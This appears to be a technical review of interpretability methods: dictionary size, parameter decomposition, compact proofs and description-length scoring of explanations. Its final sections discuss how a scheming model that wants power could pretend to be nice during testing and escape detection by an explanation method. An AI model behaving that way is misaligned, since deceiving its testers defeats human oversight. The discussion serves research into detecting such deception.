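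Many of the remaining entries were narrower versions of entries in the smaller dictionary, and some resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate how this can happen. A small dictionary can describe a blue square with the entries "blue" and "square". A larger one can have an entry for each of the nine combinations, so that only one entry is active at a time.

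To test whether the entries in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first. The second autoencoder rebuilt 49,152 entries from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four for each. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

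We can use this to describe a large dictionary in fewer bits. At 8 bits per number, the 49,152 entries take 302 million bits, while the 2,304 parts and the recipes for combining them take about 18 million. However, the recipes capture only 55 percent of the variation between entries. If the remainder follows a bell curve, this saves only about 0.6 bits per number, so sending the remainder at the original precision would use up nearly all of the saving. The entries are therefore much more divisible when a rough copy is good enough than when the copy has to be accurate.

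Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, though their evidence covers only two models. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) also varies dictionary size, training a separate autoencoder for each size with the other settings fixed. The calculation with 4,096 and 65,536 entries gives another reason to doubt that there is one right size, because the better dictionary depends on N, which is not a property of the network.

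### Splitting the weights into components

A dictionary of features describes what a network has computed, but not how the weights compute it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) decompose the weights directly in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the weights as a sum of components, each a complete set of weights, possibly with many zeros. The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

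They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank 1 is like a multiplication table, in which each number is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. A 768 by 768 matrix of rank 1 is therefore fixed by 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. The rank of any other matrix is how many such tables we have to add together to make it. With C components, the description length for one input is the sum, over the components that it uses, of

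log2 C + α × rank

The first part identifies the active component. The second is that component's complexity, measured by its rank and multiplied by a constant α. If α is 0, rank adds nothing to the total, and all the components merge into one, which is the original network. As α grows, components split until they all have rank 1.

Between these extremes, α determines how often two components must work together before they count as one. Take two components of rank 1 that are active equally often. Separately, each use costs log2 C + α bits. If we merge them, each use costs log2 C + 2α bits, but inputs that need both pay only once. Merging therefore gives a shorter description if the share of one component's uses that also involve the other is greater than

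2α / (log2 C + 2α)

With 10,000 components, the threshold is 13 percent for α = 1, 55 percent for α = 8 and 83 percent for α = 32. So two components that work together half of the time count as one mechanism when α is 1, but as two when α is 8 or 32.

Braun and colleagues introduce α as the number of bits used to state how much a component affects the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of formula to group small components into larger ones, but there α expresses how much the researcher cares about keeping the description of each input short. They did not tune α carefully, because they found the small components understandable without grouping.

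The number of components allowed to be active also affects the result. One of Braun and colleagues' toy networks computes 100 functions, each needed on 1 percent of inputs, so an input needs one function on average. When they allowed an average of 1.28 active components, the method spread some functions over several components. When they allowed an average of 1, more components contained two functions. Even so, in three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance, the method recovered those mechanisms with only small errors.

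### From toy networks to a language model

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the three aims but changed how the method identifies the components in use. The new version switches the other components off at random, fully or partly, and checks that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of components to switch off, and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

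They split the model's matrices into rank-1 pieces, but rank does not fully measure simplicity. In a theoretical example they cite, a network contains 64 separate circuits in groups of eight, and each group fits into a single rank-1 matrix. Counting active pieces gives no reason to separate the eight circuits in a group, because one piece is active whether they are separated or not.

They therefore added a penalty that is larger for one piece active on half of the inputs than the total for two pieces active on a quarter each. Part of their justification is that errors in a frequently used piece affect more outputs, so its numbers need more digits. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a piece used on n inputs needs about (1/2) log2(n) bits per number, plus a constant, as in the Bayesian information criterion. But they chose the penalty mostly by trial and error, and they say finding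 a principled measure of a component's simplicity is still an open problem.

By one count, the result has 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 205 matter for a given token. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits. The list of the pieces themselves is far longer, containing between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices the pieces belong to. The original matrices contain 28 million. Bushnaq and colleagues leave this list out of their formula for grouping pieces because its length is negligible when spread over a large dataset. In surprise accounting, the list would be part of the explanation, and stating every piece in full might be no shorter than quoting the weights.

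The requirement that unused pieces can be switched off in any combination is also a matter of degree. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the output had changed moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would rule out good descriptions, because an adversary could add up tiny effects from circuits the network is barely using. They suggest basing the standard on the changes researchers are likely to make in practice.

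### Whether a good dictionary is discovered or chosen

The best evidence that researchers discover components rather than choose them is that the number of components can stay the same when the method has room for more. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original capacity, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 components were active at least once per million tokens. In the transcoders they used for comparison, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of dictionary entries used grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

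The stable number still depends on the threshold for counting a piece as active. One run at the original capacity has 6,500 to 7,000 active pieces under one threshold and 9,972 under the other. The pieces can also differ between runs even when their number is stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best match for a piece had an average similarity of only 0.28, where identical pieces score 1 and unrelated pieces score about 0.01.

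This weakens another of their comparisons. They found that 57 percent of the entries in a small transcoder matched more than one entry in a larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. The figure for their own method was 2.7 percent. But a match required a similarity above 0.5 between the output directions of two pieces, and the best matches between runs had an average similarity of only 0.48. Many pieces may have had no match, in which case the low figure is weak evidence against splitting.

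Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent between runs, with an average best match of 0.81 for those that handle one layer at a time. But these methods keep splitting features as the dictionary grows, so consistency is not enough to show that the units are the right ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be no single correct decomposition, and that many sets of components could describe a network equally faithfully.

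The evidence supports the view that a feature dictionary depends on both the network and the code used to describe it. The network limits which dictionaries work, since most lists of 4,096 directions would reconstruct its activations badly. Within those limits, the choice of code determines how finely to divide the features, and sometimes which of several equally accurate dictionaries has the shortest description. Surprise accounting should therefore include the bits needed to specify the dictionary, even if the dictionary is considered a discovery.

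A stronger reason to leave them out would be that the same dictionary works for many networks. If 1,000 networks shared the dictionary of 65,536 entries, each one's share would be about 400,000 bits instead of 403 million. But the comparisons of size and random starting point both use dictionaries fitted to a single network, so they can't show whether that network's features would also give short descriptions of another.

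## Describing the argument: which steps are free and which cost bits

To explain a network's behaviour, we have to reason from facts about its gates, weights or features to the behaviour. Surprise accounting normally adds no bits for this reasoning. For the ten-weight network, ARC counted bits for the signs of the weights but not for the case analysis that leads from the signs to the error rate. A step adds surprise only if it could have failed for another network in the reference class. De Morgan's laws hold for every circuit, so applying them adds no bits.

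### Unlimited reasoning leaves nothing to explain

The full De Morgan pattern takes 23 bits, so under Hilton's reference class it has a probability of 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million. Every circuit with the pattern always outputs TRUE. The probability that a random circuit always outputs TRUE is therefore at least 2⁻²³. Someone who could work out every consequence of the reference class would know this, and would report at most 23 bits of surprise with no explanation at all. (The exact figure is the 4.3 bits calculated earlier, because many circuits without the pattern also always output TRUE.)

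The same argument works for any explanation E of any behaviour B. Both can't be true together more often than B is true, so

log2(1/P(E and B)) ≥ log2(1/P(B))

The left side is the total surprise with the explanation, and the right side is the total without it. If a reasoner can make unlimited deductions without adding bits, no explanation lowers the total surprise.

Hilton's explanation lowers the score from 256 bits to 23 because his starting probabilities are inconsistent. He assigns a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ to "always outputs TRUE" but 2⁻²³ to a pattern that guarantees it. The 233 bits saved come from reasoning that nobody had done when the score was 256.

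Surprise accounting therefore needs a reasoner who can't deduce everything, and the description language has to specify what that reasoner can deduce without adding bits, just as it specifies the number of bits for an OR gate. If this limit is too strict, the reasoner can't follow De Morgan's laws through the layers, and the behaviour is still surprising after all 23 facts. A reasoner who can deduce too much gives the empty explanation the lowest total surprise. Hilton's reasoner can carry a correlation from layer to layer but treats the 256 outputs as separate coin tosses.

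Suppose instead that the reasoner may run a circuit for free once its gates are specified. Specifying all 15 gates and 30 possible NOTs takes 45 bits, and running the circuit on every input then removes all the surprise. This beats both of Hilton's partial explanations, which score about 107, and comes second to the De Morgan pattern. For a circuit of the same design with N inputs, this method takes 6N − 3 bits and the De Morgan pattern takes 3N − 1, so understanding the circuit would only about halve the score, however large the circuit gets. With 64 inputs, the totals are 381 and 191 bits, although the first method requires about 18 billion billion runs.

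For the same reason, if running a network were free, the total for one with a trillion 16-bit weights could never exceed 16 trillion bits. If each successful check counts as a surprise, as it did for Christiano and colleagues, the exhaustive check of Hilton's circuit comes to 256 bits instead of 45.

### Three ways to measure an argument

There are at least three candidates for the cost of an argument.

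- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the argument down in the form that the estimator accepts.
- Information gain is how much more probable the argument makes the facts it points out, compared with the estimator's default assumptions.
- Computational cost is the number of steps it takes to run the estimator with the argument.

Description length and information gain give the same number of bits for Hilton's circuit. By default, a pair of gates is an AND above an OR with probability 1/4. Once we know the two gates are different kinds, the probability is 1/2. The gain is 1 bit per pair, or 7 bits for the seven pairs. Writing down "different" seven times also takes 7 bits.

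They can disagree when an argument is about correlations. Take an estimator that treats 100 quantities inside a network as independent unless the argument tells it to track the correlation between a given pair. It works out the size of each tracked correlation from the weights. There are 4,950 pairs. One argument tracks a single pair with a correlation of 0.99. Another tracks every pair, each with a correlation of 0.01. If the quantities follow bell curves, the measures come out as follows:

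| Measure | One strong correlation | All the weak correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, naming each pair | 12.3 bits | about 61,000 bits |
| Description length, with a one-bit term for "every pair" | 13.3 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain per input | 2.8 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Correlations to compute | 1 | 4,950 |

The argument about one pair takes less compute to run than the argument about every pair, but it has a higher information gain. It is also shorter if the language can only name individual pairs. If the language has a term for all pairs together, the argument about every pair is shorter.

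Description length also depends on what the estimator already contains. If an estimator had a one-bit option that replaced its guess with the measured answer, every behaviour would have a one-bit explanation with no surprise left over. Counting computation exposes this trick, because measuring the answer requires running the network many times. But it doesn't expose an argument that runs quickly and that someone picked from a billion others because it happened to give the right number. Counting description length would, because specifying one argument among a billion takes 30 bits.

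We could count both bits and steps, but we would need a rule for converting steps into bits. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For the circuit with 64 inputs, running every gate on every input adds only 71 bits, for a total of 452 bits to specify and run the circuit. The De Morgan pattern scores about 199 bits if each of its comparisons counts as one step. If every gate evaluation added a full bit instead, this exhaustive method would score over 10²¹ bits. Both rules favour the De Morgan pattern, the first by a factor of about two and the second by many orders of magnitude.

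### Proof length in practice

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured arguments by the amount of computation they require. Hilton used this work to show how proofs become looser as they become shorter. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92 percent of inputs on average. They attend more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copy whatever they attend to.

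Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any network with this architecture gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The other is a record of that calculation for a particular network. Gross and colleagues measured the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation. They left out the general argument because it is short by comparison.

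They wrote 102 such strategies. The simplest runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The "cubic" proof, whose work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. It relies on a theorem that if the network is right on all the simpler sequences related to a more varied one, it is also right on the more varied one. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume worst-case errors.

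| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column is meant to measure understanding. It counts the free parameters that the proof still has to fill in by looking at the network, so it is closer to counting the facts the proof needs. It doesn't always rank proofs the same way as the operation count. The proof that simplifies the attention leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the plain sub-cubic proof, but takes more operations.

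The averaging step is part of the general argument, so stating it adds nothing to the proof's length, yet it doubles the guaranteed accuracy. Suppose we need the smallest possible value of a sum whose two terms both depend on the same quantity y. If we minimise the terms separately, we may use a different value of y in each. For example, if the terms are y and −y, and y is 0 or 10, the separate minimums add up to −10, although the sum is always 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising.

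The compact proofs method of Gross and colleagues nearly reverses what surprise accounting counts. Surprise accounting adds bits for facts about the weights but none for the reader's calculations. Gross and colleagues count the calculations in a proof, but not the insight behind them or the search for useful approximations. For example, when a proof breaks a matrix into simpler pieces, they count the operations needed to check the pieces but not those needed to find them.

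The savings are much larger for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy.

Errors with no pattern are harder to bound in a proof. The part of the network that determines where it attends is a product of four matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has a small error. But a proof that approximates each matrix separately must allow for the four errors combining in the worst way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

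*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) drops the worst-case requirement for this kind of network. It estimates a slightly different quantity, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer when all the inputs are different. The reasoning roughly follows the cubic proof. In principle, an estimator is a fixed program and an argument is the advice we give it, so only the argument needs to add bits. Wu found it confusing to separate the two for this network and treated them as one object. Until someone separates them, we can't say how many bits the explanation takes.

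### Later compact proofs

In most later work on compact proofs, researchers have kept the operation count and looked for better insights, which the count doesn't include. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how such networks work. Wu and his colleagues found structure that both had missed, and used proofs to test those two accounts and their own.

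The verifier is a program that receives the weights, the group, and the interpretation written as a string. A good interpretation can reduce the computation needed, but even a false one must never make the verifier return more than the true accuracy. For reorderings of five objects, the new interpretation gave a guarantee three times faster than trying every input, and the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. The two older interpretations gave no useful guarantee on their own.

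Wu and colleagues don't count the length of the advice string, but the running time limits how much of it a program can use. A program that runs for a million steps can read at most about a million symbols. Running time therefore bounds the description length of the advice, but it doesn't measure how lucky the advice was.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies a similar standard to networks that add numbers on a clock face. An earlier team had described one layer of such a network by listing its output for every input. The paper argues that this list compresses nothing because it is as large as what it describes. It instead explains that the layer approximates an integral by summing many small pieces, one per neuron. According to Wu and colleagues, this insight makes it possible to bound the error in linear time.

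*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, using the proof's efficiency to measure the explanation's simplicity. This is hard to scale because researchers have had to write a new general argument for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such an argument automatically, at least in principle. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. The proof follows those features through the network and adds up the errors.

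For a whole model, the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything, because each layer can magnify the errors from the layers before it. If every layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024. The proof does give useful bounds within single layers. One of its error terms comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to keep that term small. With this training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 percent of the benefit of the full reconstruction in one layer of a 33-million-parameter model, compared with 10 percent under ordinary training.

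The Alignment Research Center's recent work on estimates also considers computation, but it compares an estimate's error with the computing time used, as in the matching sampling principle.

### The same theorem in a different proof system

If we do count the length of the reasoning, we have to say which rules of inference the reasoner may use. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that stronger systems can make some proofs shorter by more than any computable function can limit. A version of the idea uses a sentence about its own proofs. Take a consistent system S that can do ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the sentence

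"G has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

If S had such a short proof of G, S could also check that proof and so refute G, which would make S inconsistent. G is therefore true. S can prove G by going through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but because G is true, that proof needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If we add the axiom that S is consistent, the argument in this paragraph becomes a proof of G, which would still be short when written out in full.

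Adding an axiom is much worse than changing the universal language. A change of language alters the length of a description by at most the length of an interpreter, but no constant limits how much a new axiom can change the length of a proof. The axiom is not a fact about any particular network, so under the rule for free steps it would add no bits, however much reasoning it saved.

The proof systems that matter for circuits are weaker. "This circuit always outputs TRUE" is a tautology, a statement of propositional logic that holds for every input. In their 1979 general theory of proofs of tautologies, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow count anything as a proof system if a program can check its proofs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. One system simulates another if it can translate the other's proofs with only polynomial growth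 in length. The usual textbook systems of axioms and rules all simulate one another.

More restricted proof systems can need much longer proofs. Resolution, a method common in automated reasoning, works only with lists of alternatives. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that its shortest proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with n, where the principle is that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Samuel Buss showed two years later that the textbook systems have proofs of polynomial length. There is a similar difference in length between describing parity with XOR gates and describing it as a list of cases.

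Even when two systems simulate each other, the order of two proofs can change. Suppose that translation in either direction can at most square the length of a proof. An argument of length a in one system has a length of at most a² in the other. Its rival, of length b, has a length of at least √b there. The first argument is sure to stay ahead only if

a² < √b, or b > a⁴

A 1,000-step argument would be safely shorter than a rival only if the rival had more than a trillion steps. If we treat the operation counts of Gross and colleagues as proof lengths, the cubic proof's lead over trying every input would not be safe for four numbers, since 2⁴⁷ is less than (2²⁵)⁴ = 2¹⁰⁰. It would be safe for 20 numbers, since the cubic proof takes about 2²⁹ operations and trying every input takes 2¹⁴⁸, which is more than (2²⁹)⁴ = 2¹¹⁶. This test is pessimistic, because translating between ordinary computers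 usually adds far fewer steps than squaring the count would. But it shows that the theory of simulation guarantees little about close comparisons.

Cook and Reckhow also proved that some proof system has polynomially short proofs of every tautology if and only if the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. If they differ, then for every proof system there are circuits that always output TRUE but have no short proof of this in that system.

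### Free translation between a network and an algorithm

Many explanations consist of an algorithm and a claim that the network carries it out. Testing that claim requires translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Whether the description language charges bits for this translation can matter more than how many bits it charges for anything else.

Researchers often test such a translation with interventions. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable, which records the order of the names. Researchers translate the model's activations into the algorithm's terms, replace the part that holds the variable with its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and translate back. The test succeeds if the model now answers "Ben", as the algorithm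 predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests that succeed.

Most work of this kind allows only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a perfect translation exists between any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

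- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- No layer loses information about the input, so that different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the assumptions, the translation can contain the whole algorithm. Because an activation identifies its input, the translation can look up the input and calculate the value the algorithm's variable should have. After the intervention, the reverse translation can choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer. This procedure works whether or not the network used the variable. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting.

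Such a theorem might have little practical importance if no one could find the translations, so Sutter and colleagues trained some, using reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. One of their tasks is to decide whether two comparisons agree, as in (a = b) = (c = d). In a small trained network, linear translations worked well in early layers but much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network held the intermediate results. Non-linear translations were close to perfectly accurate in every layer, so their accuracy gave no such indication. Even on networks with random weights, the best maps reached more than 80 percent accuracy.

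The results for the task with names were more extreme. The Pythia language models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn the task, but their activations could still be matched to the algorithm. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size tested, up to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect results from the start. In this task, the networks did not even meet the fifth assumption.

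In the comparison task, however, an algorithm that copies one of the inputs to a variable stayed at about 50 percent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small. The non-linear translation also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the map had stored facts about particular names.

In surprise accounting, the natural response is to count a translation as free only if it was fixed without searching for one that works. ARC's rescaling of the ten-weight network meets this condition, but a trained map doesn't, because its parameters were trained to make the algorithm fit. The experiment with untrained networks supports this distinction, because if almost any network can be matched to the algorithm, a successful match is not evidence about what a particular network learned in training.

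Even linear translations would then take many bits. The 410-million-parameter model has activations of 1,024 numbers, and a general rotation of them has 523,776 free parameters, which take 4.2 million bits to state at 8 bits each. If the variable lies along a single direction, stating that direction is enough and takes about 8,200 bits. Explaining a choice between two names removes at most 1 bit of surprise per sentence, so the explanation would need more than 8,200 sentences to save as many bits as its translation takes, or 4.2 million if it had to state the whole rotation.

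These figures still depend on a language for maps. A language built around rotations makes linear translations short, and one built around a particular reversible network could make that network's translations short too. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older debate about probes, small models trained to read information out of a network's activations. Researchers in that debate proposed description length as one way to penalise complicated probes, but never agreed on a solution. In the naming task, the success of linear maps followed the model's real performance more closely than the success of non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

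### Several algorithms for one network

Restricting the translation does not guarantee a unique answer. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one algorithm can fit several circuits in a network, and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to illustrate the second half of this. Let a and b be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

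output = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. We can read h₁ as "a OR b" and h₂ as "a AND b", so the network computes "OR but not AND". We can also read the network as adding two binary digits, where h₁ is the total, h₂ is the digit to carry, and the output is the digit that remains. Both readings are correct for all four inputs.

If reasoning is free and only facts about the weights add bits, the two readings have the same score, because they rest on the same weights and each follows from the other. It then does no harm that the explanation isn't unique. But if the explanation has to state its algorithm, one reading takes fewer bits in a language with logic gates, and the other takes fewer in a language with arithmetic.

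Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether two networks share an algorithm without stating what the algorithm is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variants and the other network should each be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a network always resembles its own variants more, the score is 0.

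They tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms by hand, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with one another. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting algorithms. On the task with names, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier studies, which had found a different circuit in each family.

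The method partly answers Méloux and colleagues. It can show that a small network is a fair stand-in for a large one without anyone choosing a vocabulary for the algorithm. But using it requires knowing which parts of a network can be safely altered, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that other researchers had already found. The method also measures resemblance by how well a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. Two networks could run the same algorithm but look different because their encodings of its variables are non-linearly related, so the choice of permitted maps still affects the result.

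The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability.

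## Which facts the language treats as needing no explanation

So far we have taken the behaviour as given and counted only the bits needed to explain it. But we also have to state the behaviour, and the language we use affects whether there is anything to explain.

### When a coincidence needs a reason

In a discussion of Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, a reader objected that most true statements are arbitrary and hold for no reason, and that only mathematicians' taste can pick out the others. Hilton answered that ARC hopes to use the complexity of the statement instead of taste. Suppose a possibility takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1 percent of the time. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions of that length. If each describes something equally unlikely, about 10 will come true by chance, so finding one is no reason to look for an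 explanation.

Suppose that another language can state the same possibility in 3 bits. It has only eight descriptions that short, and the expected number that come true is 0.08. The occurrence is then mildly surprising, because the chance that any of the eight would come true is about 1 in 13. If the possibility should occur only one time in 1,000, the expected number is about 1 in the first language and 0.008 in the second, so only someone using the second language would look for a reason.

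Hilton's general rule is that a coincidence that takes n bits to state has a reason if its probability is far below 2^(−n). We can therefore measure how much a coincidence calls for explanation by its surprise minus the length of its statement:

log2(1/p) − n

For the 1 percent possibility, this is 6.6 − 10 = −3.4 bits in the first language and 6.6 − 3 = 3.6 bits in the second.

Both languages limit the chance of false alarms, provided that nobody changes them after seeing the facts. If a statement's surprise exceeds its length n by at least s bits, its probability is at most 2^(−n) × 2^(−s). By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−n) over all statements in the language is at most 1, so the chance that any such statement comes true is at most 2^(−s). This bound holds in every language, but the choice of language affects which facts are flagged as needing explanation.

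The difference is large for a parity circuit, which outputs TRUE when an odd number of its eight inputs are TRUE. If we treat its 256 outputs as coin tosses, they carry 256 bits of surprise. With XOR gates, the behaviour takes 28 bits to state, which leaves 228 bits to explain. With AND, OR and NOT and no reuse of results, it takes 189 bits, which leaves 67. In a language that allows only ORs of ANDs or a plain list of outputs, the shortest statement is the list, which takes all 256 bits. That leaves nothing to explain, so parity looks no more remarkable than any other table of outputs.

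Some coincidences are so large that the choice of language doesn't matter. Hilton imagines that 11 percent of the first million digits of π are 3s, instead of the expected 10 percent. For random digits, this would carry about 780 bits of surprise. Because the coincidence can be stated in a short sentence, it would be remarkable in any ordinary language.

Surprise accounting does not subtract the length of the statement. This matters when we have to choose which of a network's many behaviours to explain. It doesn't affect how we rank explanations of a single behaviour, because they would all lose the same number of bits.

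### "Obama" follows "Barack"

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks this choice is where ARC's plans are most likely to fail. He made his argument in a series of posts in 2025, which ARC recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason lies in American history, which nobody expects to find inside GPT-2. Matolcsi calls this kind of fact about the training data an empirical regularity, and an explanation of the network has to state it without explaining why it holds.

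But once a language allows brute facts, someone can use them to avoid explaining anything. A model may behave nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to. If "the model behaves nicely when asked" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation counts as complete without showing whether the model is deceiving its testers. Matolcsi wants a language in which this statement is easy to break into parts. For a scheming model, those parts would be that it wants power and that pretending to be nice during testing helps it get power.

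Surprise accounting alone does not separate the two cases. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so naming two of them takes about 31 bits. Suppose that "Barack" occurs 10,000 times in some text, and that the default probability of "Obama" is one in 10,000. Stating that "Obama" follows 90 percent of the time removes an average of about 11.5 bits of surprise per occurrence, or about 115,000 bits in total, which is far more than the 31 bits that the brute fact adds.

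Suppose a model behaves nicely in 10,000 tests, each of which it could have failed with probability 1/2. The bare statement that it behaves nicely might take 50 bits, and it removes all 10,000 bits of surprise. The account with the two hidden motives removes the same surprise but takes 100 bits, 50 for each motive. The bare statement scores better because it is shorter, so the deception goes undetected. To reverse this ranking, the language would have to assign more than 100 bits to the bare statement about niceness, or forbid it, while still allowing the one about "Obama".

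### Apples and the Moon

A language can also demand too much explanation. Matolcsi imagines a model that knows and uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never learned a theory that connects them. An explanation of the model's behaviour has to mention both facts, and by most standards it would be better if it derived them from gravity.

Suppose that two facts take 100 bits each to state separately, for a total of 200. If the law of gravity takes 120 bits and deriving each fact from it takes another 20, the theory is shorter, at 160 bits. In a language with no convenient way to write the law, the law might take 300 bits. The theory would then take 340 bits, and stating the facts separately would be shorter. Neither result depends on what the model has learned.

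Matolcsi mainly worries about how much compute the search needs. In 2025, ARC planned to build the explanation while the model trained, using compute equal to some percentage of that used for training. A scoring rule would reward the search for explaining important things, and the search would start with the easiest ones. If the rule rewards explaining gravity, the search may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches the deception. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing this effort "capacity allocation".

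The obvious remedy is to explain only the model's own thinking and leave out its beliefs about the world, but Matolcsi gives three reasons why this doesn't help:

- The two are probably hard to separate.
- Some beliefs about the world matter for safety. To estimate how often a model would see a signal to start a coup, for example, we need to know what it expects to see after release.
- A model's own thinking may be full of patterns that the model can't explain either, as human psychology is.

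The scoring rule would therefore have to reward only explanations that the model itself knows. Matolcsi doubts that this makes sense. He thinks it would be meaningless to talk about understanding in the small networks that find the second-largest number. He also doesn't see how ARC's proposals for modelling activations could lead to a language that meets this requirement.

ARC also considered directing the search by assuming a reliable but slow detector of catastrophic actions. The search would then only have to explain why the detector so rarely fires. This specifies the behaviour precisely, but according to Matolcsi, nobody had a plan for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

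### Borrowing the allocation from training

One commenter who defended ARC's plan replied that training already solves the same problem. A network doesn't have room to memorise separately that apples fall and that pears fall, but it must memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, determines which facts the network stores and which it derives, without any explicit rule. If the scoring rule for explanations ran parallel to training, it would treat a fact as brute (needing no explanation) only where training did. The commenter expected that training would not treat deception as brute, because deception is intentional by definition.

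An explanation modelled on training would rightly leave out the theory of gravity if the model never learned it, because no weights would express it. Modelling explanations on training also replaces an arbitrary description language with one that comes from the architecture and the training procedure.

The answer, apparently from Matolcsi, was that training is easier than explanation. A preference for simple models, plus data, is enough to explain why networks use their capacity well, but it does not rule out scheming. An explanation has to devote capacity to scheming even if this neither improves the model's predictions nor makes the account simpler, yet it must not devote capacity to the many other things that don't affect performance. He saw no way to construct a prior that meets both requirements.

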